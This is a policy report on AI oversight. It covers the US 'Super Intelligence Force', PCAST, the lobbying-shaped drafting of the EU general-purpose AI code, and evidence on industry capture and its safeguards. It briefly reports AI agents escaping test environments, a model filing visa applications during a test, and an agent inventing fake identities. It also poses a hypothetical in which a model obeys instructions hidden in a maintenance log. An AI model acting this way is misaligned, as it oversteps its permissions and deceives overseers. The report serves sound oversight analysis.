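On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that the group has no statutory authority and no budget.

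Two of the four had worked in the technology business, Kupor as a senior partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Michael as an executive at Uber. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) places Michael and Sacks among those wary of new regulation and reports that Wiles and Bessent have encouraged some oversight. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the group would assess AI's risks while preventing overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The group had thus committed to preventing overregulation before it assessed the risks.

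Since all four leaders are federal officials, the Advisory Committee Act probably doesn't require the group to meet in public. It held its first official meeting on October 15 and then had 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to finish its work. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Michael's assignment is the most likely to reveal unforeseen risks. He is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In the group's first case, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, which few officials are likely to have predicted. The group's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

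Companies may still hesitate to say much. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments, so a frank report to the group could become evidence against the company that sent it. Aviation regulators have long dealt with this problem by promising not to punish pilots for most honest mistakes they report promptly. A similar promise for AI companies would need to exclude reckless conduct and give the government a right to check the facts.

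Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group sought a broader view of the risks by asking PCAST to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Officials chose the subject, but the people they asked to study it have a large stake in the findings.

Trump named 13 members to PCAST in March 2026. All but one were technology executives and at least nine were billionaires, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Larry Ellison of Oracle. Among the other appointees, Catz had served on the national security commission, and Huang and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, had served on the Homeland Security board. The list did not include Altman, Elon Musk or anyone from Microsoft (Fortune,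 2026). The only academic was John Martinis, a physicist known for quantum computing, so the council will need outside help with biosecurity.

The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* objects that earlier councils consisted of doctors, academics and research scientists, while most of these members have large investments in AI and cryptocurrency. The group campaigns against corporate influence, but the membership list supports its complaint. Zuckerberg lobbied against the May draft of the early-access order and will now advise on how to hold developers accountable.

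PCAST must follow the Advisory Committee Act, so outsiders should be able to attend its meetings and read most of its papers. It could make its study more credible by taking testimony from UK AISI and the US testing center, and by attributing each finding to a source, as the National AI Advisory Committee did.

Kupor plans to seek advice from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. That could bring in people like the pump engineer whom the water ministry never met. But the law probably doesn't require Kupor's group to publish the advice, so the public may not learn whether the group considered it.

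## The drafting of the European code of practice for general-purpose AI

Companies can also help write the rules that will apply to them. Thirteen independent experts drafted the European Union's code of practice between October 2024 and July 2025. Roughly 1,000 participants commented on it, including the developers of the most advanced AI models.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers general-purpose AI models such as those behind chatbots. It also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test those models with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act doesn't list the risks or specify the tests, so the code of practice does both until formal European standards are ready.

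The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products that use those models. It presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence, published *Coded for Privileged Access*. It reports that lobbying by technology companies had helped to weaken the AI Act before the code was drafted. In December 2023, after 36 hours of negotiation, lawmakers cut most of the binding duties for general-purpose AI and left important protections for fundamental rights and copyright to a voluntary code.

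### What a company gains by signing

A developer that offers a model in the EU must obey the Act whether or not it signs the code. A company that signs can show that it complies by following the code, and the European Commission says this will bring a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way and may face closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

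Because signing is voluntary, the companies had some power over the text. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without their signatures, so the drafters wanted to give them "enough to get them to sign".

### The drafters and the participants

The Commission appointed the 13 experts in September 2024 to lead four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards and companies' internal governance. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Markus Anderljung, who had written with Kolt about the information that governments lack.

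They produced four versions:

- The first draft, in November 2024, set out general measures and many open questions. The drafters had already received nearly 430 submissions.
- The second draft, on December 19, added much more detail, including numerical targets.
- The third draft, on March 11, 2025, dropped the targets. It had two commitments for all developers and 16 more for those whose models pose systemic risks.
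- The final code came out on July 10, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

Participants did not have equal access to the drafters. Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory found 15 American companies, nearly half the total, on a reported list of those invited. About 350 other organizations, including civil society groups, universities and smaller companies, could not attend. Several sources said these organizations never received the minutes, despite a promise to share them.

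In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the Commission's AI Office normally considered the top ten. Nobody could unmute themselves or comment in writing during a meeting. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and didn't get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

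### How three provisions changed

The sides disagreed about which risks companies must assess, when outsiders must test a model, and how much effort companies must spend looking for new dangers. These provisions changed as follows:

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Final code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale discrimination | Always a systemic risk | Always a systemic risk | Companies consider it and decide whether it is systemic |
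| Outside testing before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Only if the company can't show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | Required, with two exceptions |
| Open-ended search for dangers | "Significant amounts" of work | Suggested target of 10% of research hours at large companies | Required, but with no set amount |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) kept discrimination on the list but added an optional category of "additional risks", such as invasions of privacy. In papers sent to EU member states, Google and Microsoft then argued in identical words that discrimination belonged in the optional category. The third draft moved it there, so companies had to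 check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's advanced capabilities.

According to 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025), supporters of the change argued that the shorter list matched safety frameworks many companies already used, and that discrimination arises more clearly in finished products than in the underlying model. The letter answers that only one of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, which means that copying them reproduced their omissions.

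The second reason is better, because a bank's lending software may discriminate even if the model inside it is sound. But Singapore's testers found plenty of bias just by typing questions into models, so a model's developer can look for it too. A legal argument also supports the change. The Act's definition requires the risk to be specific to advanced models, and discrimination may not be, because old and simple software can discriminate too.

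The first draft proposed outside tests of a kind the AI Act didn't provide for, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out. In the second draft, the chairs explained that some participants wanted stricter requirements and others wanted outside testing to be voluntary. They settled on requiring it only under certain conditions. In March 2025, the European think tank interface (2025) wrote that the question "remains fiercely contested".

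The final code normally requires outside testing. A company can skip it if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it searches properly and finds no qualified tester. Any model on the market before the code came out can serve as the safe comparison, even if it never went through the code's full assessment, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This is generous, but the new model must not score noticeably higher on relevant tests unless the increase adds no material risk, so a model with a real advance in dangerous abilities should not qualify.

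The company must also let independent researchers test a model for free after its release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The researchers must have access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These terms are close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024, although the company sets the criteria for choosing the researchers.

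The second draft suggested that large companies spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety work, the equivalent of 50 people at a company with 500 full-time researchers. Another suggested target tied the engineering time spent on bringing out a model's dangerous abilities to the time spent on the company's largest non-safety project.

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that requiring fixed shares of engineering hours would lock in current methods and discourage automation. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed all such targets and told participants not to expect them in the final code. The objection has some force, since a company could meet a quota with useless work. But the drafters could have required companies to report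 their hours without setting a quota.

### Looking for risks that are not on the list

The final code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. But a company can't stop there. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires it to look for others before it releases a model:

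1. It lists risks that the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code gives examples to draw on, including accidents, discrimination, damage to infrastructure and the concentration of power.
2. It examines each one to decide whether it is systemic. This includes asking whether the risk is specific to advanced capabilities and how far it could spread.
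3. For each systemic risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess the risks again.

For the first step, the company must consider serious incidents and near misses involving its own model or similar ones. The fake identities that an AI agent invented during UK AISI's tests would be an example. The company must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's scientific panel. This information can help it find a danger its own staff would have missed.

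Suppose a developer's model may soon run water plants, and an engineer suspects that it will follow instructions hidden in a maintenance log. This danger belongs on the developer's first list because it threatens infrastructure, even though it isn't one of the four named risks, except perhaps as a form of cyberattack. The developer might then argue that weaker models also follow hidden instructions, so the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and needs no further work. The AI Office could reply that nobody would trust a weaker model with a water plant. The developer makes the first judgment, but it must report to the AI Office how it identified risks, so officials can at least challenge that account.

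Another weakness in the duty to search is that a company might never test for a danger it leaves off its initial list of risks. The first draft asked companies to do open-ended testing to "identify new risks". The final code requires such testing for each systemic risk the company has already identified, with the aim of finding unexpected behavior.

Even so, the code is a firmer legal attempt to deal with unforeseen risks than the American arrangements, which mostly depend on what a company agrees to share. Signatories normally have to give the AI Office their full report by the time a model goes on the market. They have two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET judged that the code could meaningfully improve AI safety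 if enough companies adopted it.

### The charge of capture

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had used privileged access to weaken the code. Their main evidence, apart from the separate workshops, is that the third draft matched requests the companies had made. For example, Google and Microsoft objected to a duty to check the copyright status of data from other companies. The third draft changed this to a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

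The groups also investigated the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, which led the consortium, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. The second firm, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several large model developers. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had paying members that included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

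Insiders said the consultants organized meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments for the drafters. Whoever summarizes hundreds of comments can influence which ones the drafters notice, but the investigation doesn't show that the consultants slanted any summaries. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. In June, Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups had taken the matter to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions.

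Complaints about access continued until the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access late in the process. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, the Commission planned workshops with companies on July 2 and 3 to present the final text, including copyright provisions it had not circulated earlier. The week before, a group including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton had urged the Commission to resist industry pressure.

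The US government added to the companies' pressure on the Commission by sending it a letter against the code, Euronews (2025) reported. Fear of a trade dispute may have influenced some of the changes as much as the companies' arguments did.

### The replies

Neither the Commission nor its AI Office answered the two groups' questions before the groups published. The Commission had credited independent experts with the text and mentioned plans for extra workshops with civil society when it announced the third draft (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). One workshop took place, but a participant from the free-speech group Article 19 said the organizers warned that only minor changes were still possible.

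The chairs described the second draft as an attempted compromise between developers, civil society and others. Those responsible for the safety chapter later wrote that it had required "difficult trade-offs" within legal constraints, but they called it the best framework of its kind in the world.

The companies thought they had too little influence. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. The other organizations did heavily outnumber the developers, but they did not each get more time with the chairs. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that the requirements went beyond the Act. That argument was reasonable for outside testing, which the first draft had added, but weaker for discrimination, because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights.

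A company's objection can also improve a rule. The first draft required companies to give the AI Office the same risk report they used internally. Some participants warned that lawyers might insist on approving research into risks before it began. The chairs dropped the requirement and asked for the reasoning behind a release instead. Officials lost a way to catch companies that told the AI Office less than they recorded internally, but a rule that discouraged staff from looking for dangers would have been worse.

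### Whether the public lost

The text moved towards the companies' positions on discrimination, copyright and research hours. On discrimination, the companies' identical requests and the change that followed in the next draft are good evidence of influence, though the drafters also had a legal reason for the change. The third draft probably left the public worse off, because developers could more easily ignore a harm that the Act was meant to cover. The final code partly corrected this by including discrimination among the examples that companies must draw on.

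The code's rules on outside testing are evidence against the charge. The industry paper opposed giving outside evaluators broad access, engineering support and computing power, but the final code kept strong rights of access. Keeping them probably served the public. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. Almost all of them thought such audits were technically feasible.

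The code as a whole looks like weak capture at most, in Carpenter and Moss's terms, because the public is still better off with it than without it. The unequal access is harder to defend. The drafters needed to ask developers which tests were practical, and some of those conversations may have involved trade secrets. But the drafters could have published minutes with the secrets removed, or let a few independent experts attend as the kind of third party Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

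### Signing and enforcement

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code in August 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI also signed. Google warned when it signed that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

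Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta's refusal is a reason to doubt that the companies got everything they wanted, though a company may reject even a weak rule.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

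The Commission could not yet use these powers when the United States restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rules also apply mainly to models on the EU market, so they may not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic limited to selected American organizations. But a model that is good at breaking into computers can endanger Europeans from anywhere.

Enforcement also depends on expert staff. When the code came out, the chairs of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and to recruit as aggressively as UK AISI does. They had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 developers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They also warned that constant deadlines left nobody at the office assigned to track new developments in frontier AI, and proposed a technical team for this. Without such a team,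 officials may not recognize an unforeseen risk in a company's report.

### The scientific panel

The Act also provides for a scientific panel of experts independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model, and can appoint panel members to help. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information it needs for its work.

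After an alert, the Commission may also classify a model trained with fewer than 10^25 calculations as posing systemic risk, which brings it under the stricter rules. This is useful because computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a small model trained for biology could be more dangerous than a large general one.

The panel can't restrict a model itself, and the Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. The panel can still influence companies directly, because signatories must consider relevant information from it when they list possible risks. If the panel published a warning about instructions hidden in maintenance logs, every signatory would have to consider that warning in its next full assessment, whether or not the Commission opened a case.

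## Evidence on industry influence and on safeguards against it

Google and Microsoft asked for the same change to the European code and got it in the next draft, but one case can't show how often companies succeed. To find out, researchers have interviewed experts, sorted news reports and compared public comments with the rules that followed.

### What experts and journalists report

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), in January and February of that year. The experts were mostly American and included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

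| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steer officials towards some problems and remedies and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, invite officials to dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Provide money or computing power to researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold some facts and promote favorable ones | 9 |
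| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for content and build ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund candidates, offer speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Send more material than officials can read | 1 |

Few interviewees mentioned information overload, the problem Wagner found at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). That fits the view that officials have too little information about frontier AI. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details because they know far more about them. No interviewee described regulators who identified with the AI industry, as bank regulators did with banks in Kwak's account.

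Agenda-setting got 15 mentions and donations got four, but these counts don't measure how much each channel changed policy, since an expert can notice a channel without knowing whether it worked. To measure that, researchers would need to know what officials would have decided without the companies' influence. The sample was also small and not random, and showing people a list may prompt them to agree with it. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably disagree about whether a given rule served the public. Most of them did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

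*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) defines 27 patterns of corporate capture and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the final talks on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, all held between 2023 and 2025. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and cases of companies breaking or stretching existing laws. The study is a useful catalog of tactics, but it counts only what journalists chose to cover. Some statements it counts as capture may also be correct, such as an executive's claim that a rule would slow innovation.

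### Who brings evidence to regulators

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They collected 13,698 comments, then removed duplicates and those shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used AI models to help extract and classify the sources each comment cited.

Companies' comments to agencies cited less than those of every other kind of organization, which suggests that companies were not swamping agencies with technical literature. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

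Of the 779 commenters, 38 organizations accounted for 55% of all self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how information capture happens. That seems right, but citations are a poor measure of who holds the important facts. If only the developer has tested a model, it can describe the results in one sentence without citing anything, and outsiders can't make up for not having those results by citing more sources. The study also doesn't show whether regulators used any of the evidence, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule.

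Older research on other industries does look at the final rules. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analyzed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that only business comments influenced the final text. Their influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. Earlier studies had found little sign of a bias toward business.

Later results are mixed. Alexander Love, whose work Tran and colleagues review, examined 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about economically important rules, but did so less often when a comment asked for a substantive change rather than just clearer wording.

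Overall, this is moderate evidence that business comments have influenced American rules, but weak evidence about AI. Industry also has contact with regulators that the public doesn't see. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* describes a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic substances, which found that regulated firms supplied most of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials.

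### What companies spend

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company.

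Companies that specialize in AI spend less, but their budgets are growing quickly. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the same quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. The figures in Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) add up to $4.4 million for the same three companies, perhaps because the two groups treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently.

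Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections.

These figures don't show whether the lobbying succeeded, and the companies don't all want the same thing. Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on subjects that included export controls and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Some of that spending may have been defensive, since the company was in a dispute with the administration. But even companies that disagree about regulation can crowd out people who can't afford a lobbyist, and Alphabet alone paid for 111 lobbyists in the second quarter.

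### Rules that favor large companies

Some critics worry more about strict rules that only large companies can afford to follow than about weak rules. The $2 million test in the water-plant example would cost 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $10 billion a year, but 20% for one that brings in $10 million.

The effect of AI rules on competition came up in only three of Wei's 17 interviews. Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. An economist said that barriers to entry don't matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. That is a good answer for today's frontier, but Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set there will soon cover smaller firms, because models improve so fast. He would regulate the leading companies instead of particular models.

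California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, partly takes this approach. Its strictest requirements apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This protects small firms, but a small firm could still build a dangerous model.

### Governments that bend companies or testers

Governments can also influence companies. Dickinson warns that laws written for one technology give officials more room to enforce them selectively against companies they dislike. The removal of Collin Burns, the order to stop publishing test results and the Pentagon's action against Anthropic suggest that this worry is reasonable. But Dickinson's remedy, to rely on general law, would not have prevented the shutdown of Fable 5, because officials used existing export controls rather than a new AI statute.

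Another remedy is to avoid giving one agency all the power. Ball proposes that the government authorize and oversee several private bodies, which would certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over misuse of their models. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, similarly argues that officials might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and would hear from several sources of expertise.

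The weakness is that private regulators would sell their services to the companies they check. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulators and companies might cooperate to cheat on the government's goals. Politicians could also pressure a regulator by threatening to withdraw its authorization. Competition among regulators would therefore help only if somebody regularly retested their work and published the results.

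### Technical staff on the public payroll

Staff who can run their own tests don't have to accept a company's description of its model. The cases offer good practical evidence for this safeguard. The US testing center found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and the National Hurricane Center could tell a good AI model from a poor one because it had decades of experience scoring forecasts. But no study has compared similar agencies with and without such staff.

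Companies have helped fund technical positions in Congress, and one of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staffer, said that more expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That may be an improvement, because some strict proposals are unworkable, but when a sponsor pays the adviser, it is hard to tell good advice from the sponsor's influence. Public funding removes that doubt. It should also cover computing power, because an engineer who must borrow a developer's computers still depends on that developer.

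Public money doesn't protect staff from politicians, so a testing agency also needs a legal duty to publish.

### More than one independent source

A second source can catch what the first missed or left out. Suppose each of three testers has a 20% chance of missing a flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three use the same method, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and that chance could be close to 20%.

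An expert at a research organization told Wei and colleagues that apparent industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. But three companies that belong to one trade association may amount to one independent source. Officials should therefore consult people with different methods, employers and funding, not just more people.

The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially comments from coalitions of different kinds of organizations. This suggests that varied coalitions are more persuasive, but not that the resulting rules are better. For AI, the best argument for a second source is still the shutdown of Fable 5.

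### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure and recusal take little effort, but they depend on somebody checking. An academic told Wei that government ethics offices review conflicts of interest in AI less rigorously than in older fields because they don't know the industry or the kinds of jobs in it.

Most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough to curb industry influence. One expert in Europe thought publishing lobbyists' meetings would help slightly. Another said that the American laws on lobbying and foreign agents work because the government enforces them strictly.

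Disclosure is more useful when it concerns a specific claim. An agency could ask commenters to mark any cited research that they produced or paid for. Tran's team needed software and several databases to identify such research, and an official reading a stack of comments has neither. The label would show officials where to seek a second opinion, though it wouldn't prove the research wrong.

### Waiting periods between jobs

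A waiting period bars former officials from certain work for a time after they leave government. It is meant to make it harder for officials to trade favors for a job, and for companies to hire them for their recent contacts.

Wei's interviewees disagreed about how serious the problem was. Some thought moves from government to industry were not yet a major issue, while others expected more of them once rules were in force and companies needed people who understood those rules. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who had been critical of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision of the AI Act that would have exempted it.

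The published evidence doesn't establish how long restrictions on former officials should last. Knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly, so much of an official's inside knowledge is obsolete after even a six-month ban. For the same reason, a ban harms a researcher's career more than a banker's. A narrow ban on contacting the former agency seems better than a ban on working in the industry, because a researcher could accept it without giving up a career.

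### Records that officials publish later

If officials publish records of their meetings after a delay, as they could have done for the bank chiefs' meeting in April, the records need to include meetings held before an agency proposes a rule. Susan Webb Yackee's *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* examines private conversations at this stage, when lobbyists can shape the draft or keep a subject off the agenda. The public comments alone won't reveal either kind of influence. A European expert told Wei that this first stage may be the most important because it settles what the draft looks like.

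Even a basic record of meetings can show how often officials meet with industry. Senior members of the European Commission must register their meetings with lobbyists, and campaigners used the register to calculate that 77% of the registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. The figure doesn't show what anyone said in those meetings or whether it affected policy.

Requiring records can also push people to talk where no record is kept. If a rule covers meetings but not phone calls, people will phone, and such a rule would have missed the calls to Trump before the early-access order. Even so, logging names, dates and subjects takes little effort, and a company with an urgent warning has no good reason to object to it.

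### Assessors whom developers don't pay

An auditor who depends on a developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. One solution is for developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign the auditors.

The best evidence on safeguards against industry influence comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two other economists published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

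The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the payment alone mattered. Pollution is also easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model. But the experiment was a randomized trial that found a large effect, and no other safeguard here has evidence that strong. A testing agency could copy the design. However, few firms can audit a frontier model. If there are only four and all hope to work for developers later, random assignment will not make them fully independent.

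### Seats for public-interest experts

Opening a process to everyone does not give everyone influence. In *Lost in the Flood*, Balla, Beck and colleagues studied mass comment campaigns at the EPA, in which many people send similar letters. The agency acknowledged the campaigns, but they had no clear association with the substance of its rules. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

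A consumer group would therefore probably gain more from one engineer with access to test results than from 10,000 letters. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed something similar, but the evidence for it in AI is indirect. Universities bring more research to regulators than companies do, yet few of them can examine the internals of a frontier model. Officials could pay a small number of outside experts and give them the same evidence that the developer gives the agency. They should rotate the experts and check whether developers fund the experts' laboratories.

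### Employees who warn officials

A company might not report a danger that its own staff know about, and an employee who reports it risks dismissal or a lawsuit. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticized the company. Birhane and colleagues list retaliation against whistleblowers as one of the industry's tactics.

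SB 53 has protected some of these employees since January 2026. It covers staff at frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employers may not punish them for telling California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

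The law has two gaps that matter for unforeseen risks. It covers only staff whose job involves safety, although California's general law protects other employees who report illegal conduct. It also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. If a product engineer noticed that a model followed instructions hidden in a water plant's maintenance log, the engineer's job and the risk might both fall outside the law.

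The European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous channel in November 2025 for reporting suspected violations of the AI Act. People can submit reports in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people, including contractors and former staff, from retaliation for reporting violations of the Act. The directive probably offers little protection to an engineer in San Francisco, because American courts would handle a dismissal there.

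The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of the gap in the United States. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no law was broken. Companies could not make staff sign these rights away. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court.

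There is little public information about how often people have used the Californian or European routes. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports. A low number could mean either that companies behave well or that employees are afraid to report. The protection is worth having anyway, because it places little burden on honest companies and may be the only way for officials to learn of a danger that an employer is hiding.

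### When safeguards conflict

The clearest conflict is between recusal and the need for technical skill. Suppose only two of a testing center's 12 engineers understand a developer's safety filters, because they used to build them. If the center bars both from the test, the other ten may miss a flaw. If it lets them lead, they may go easy on old colleagues or trust their own design too much. The center could have the two explain the filters and suggest attacks, then let others run the tests and write the conclusions. This takes longer, but it uses their knowledge without letting them decide what the test concludes.

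Strict ethics rules can also leave the government with fewer experts and make it rely more on companies. Wei and colleagues want tougher limits on job moves but warn about this effect, which higher pay would reduce.

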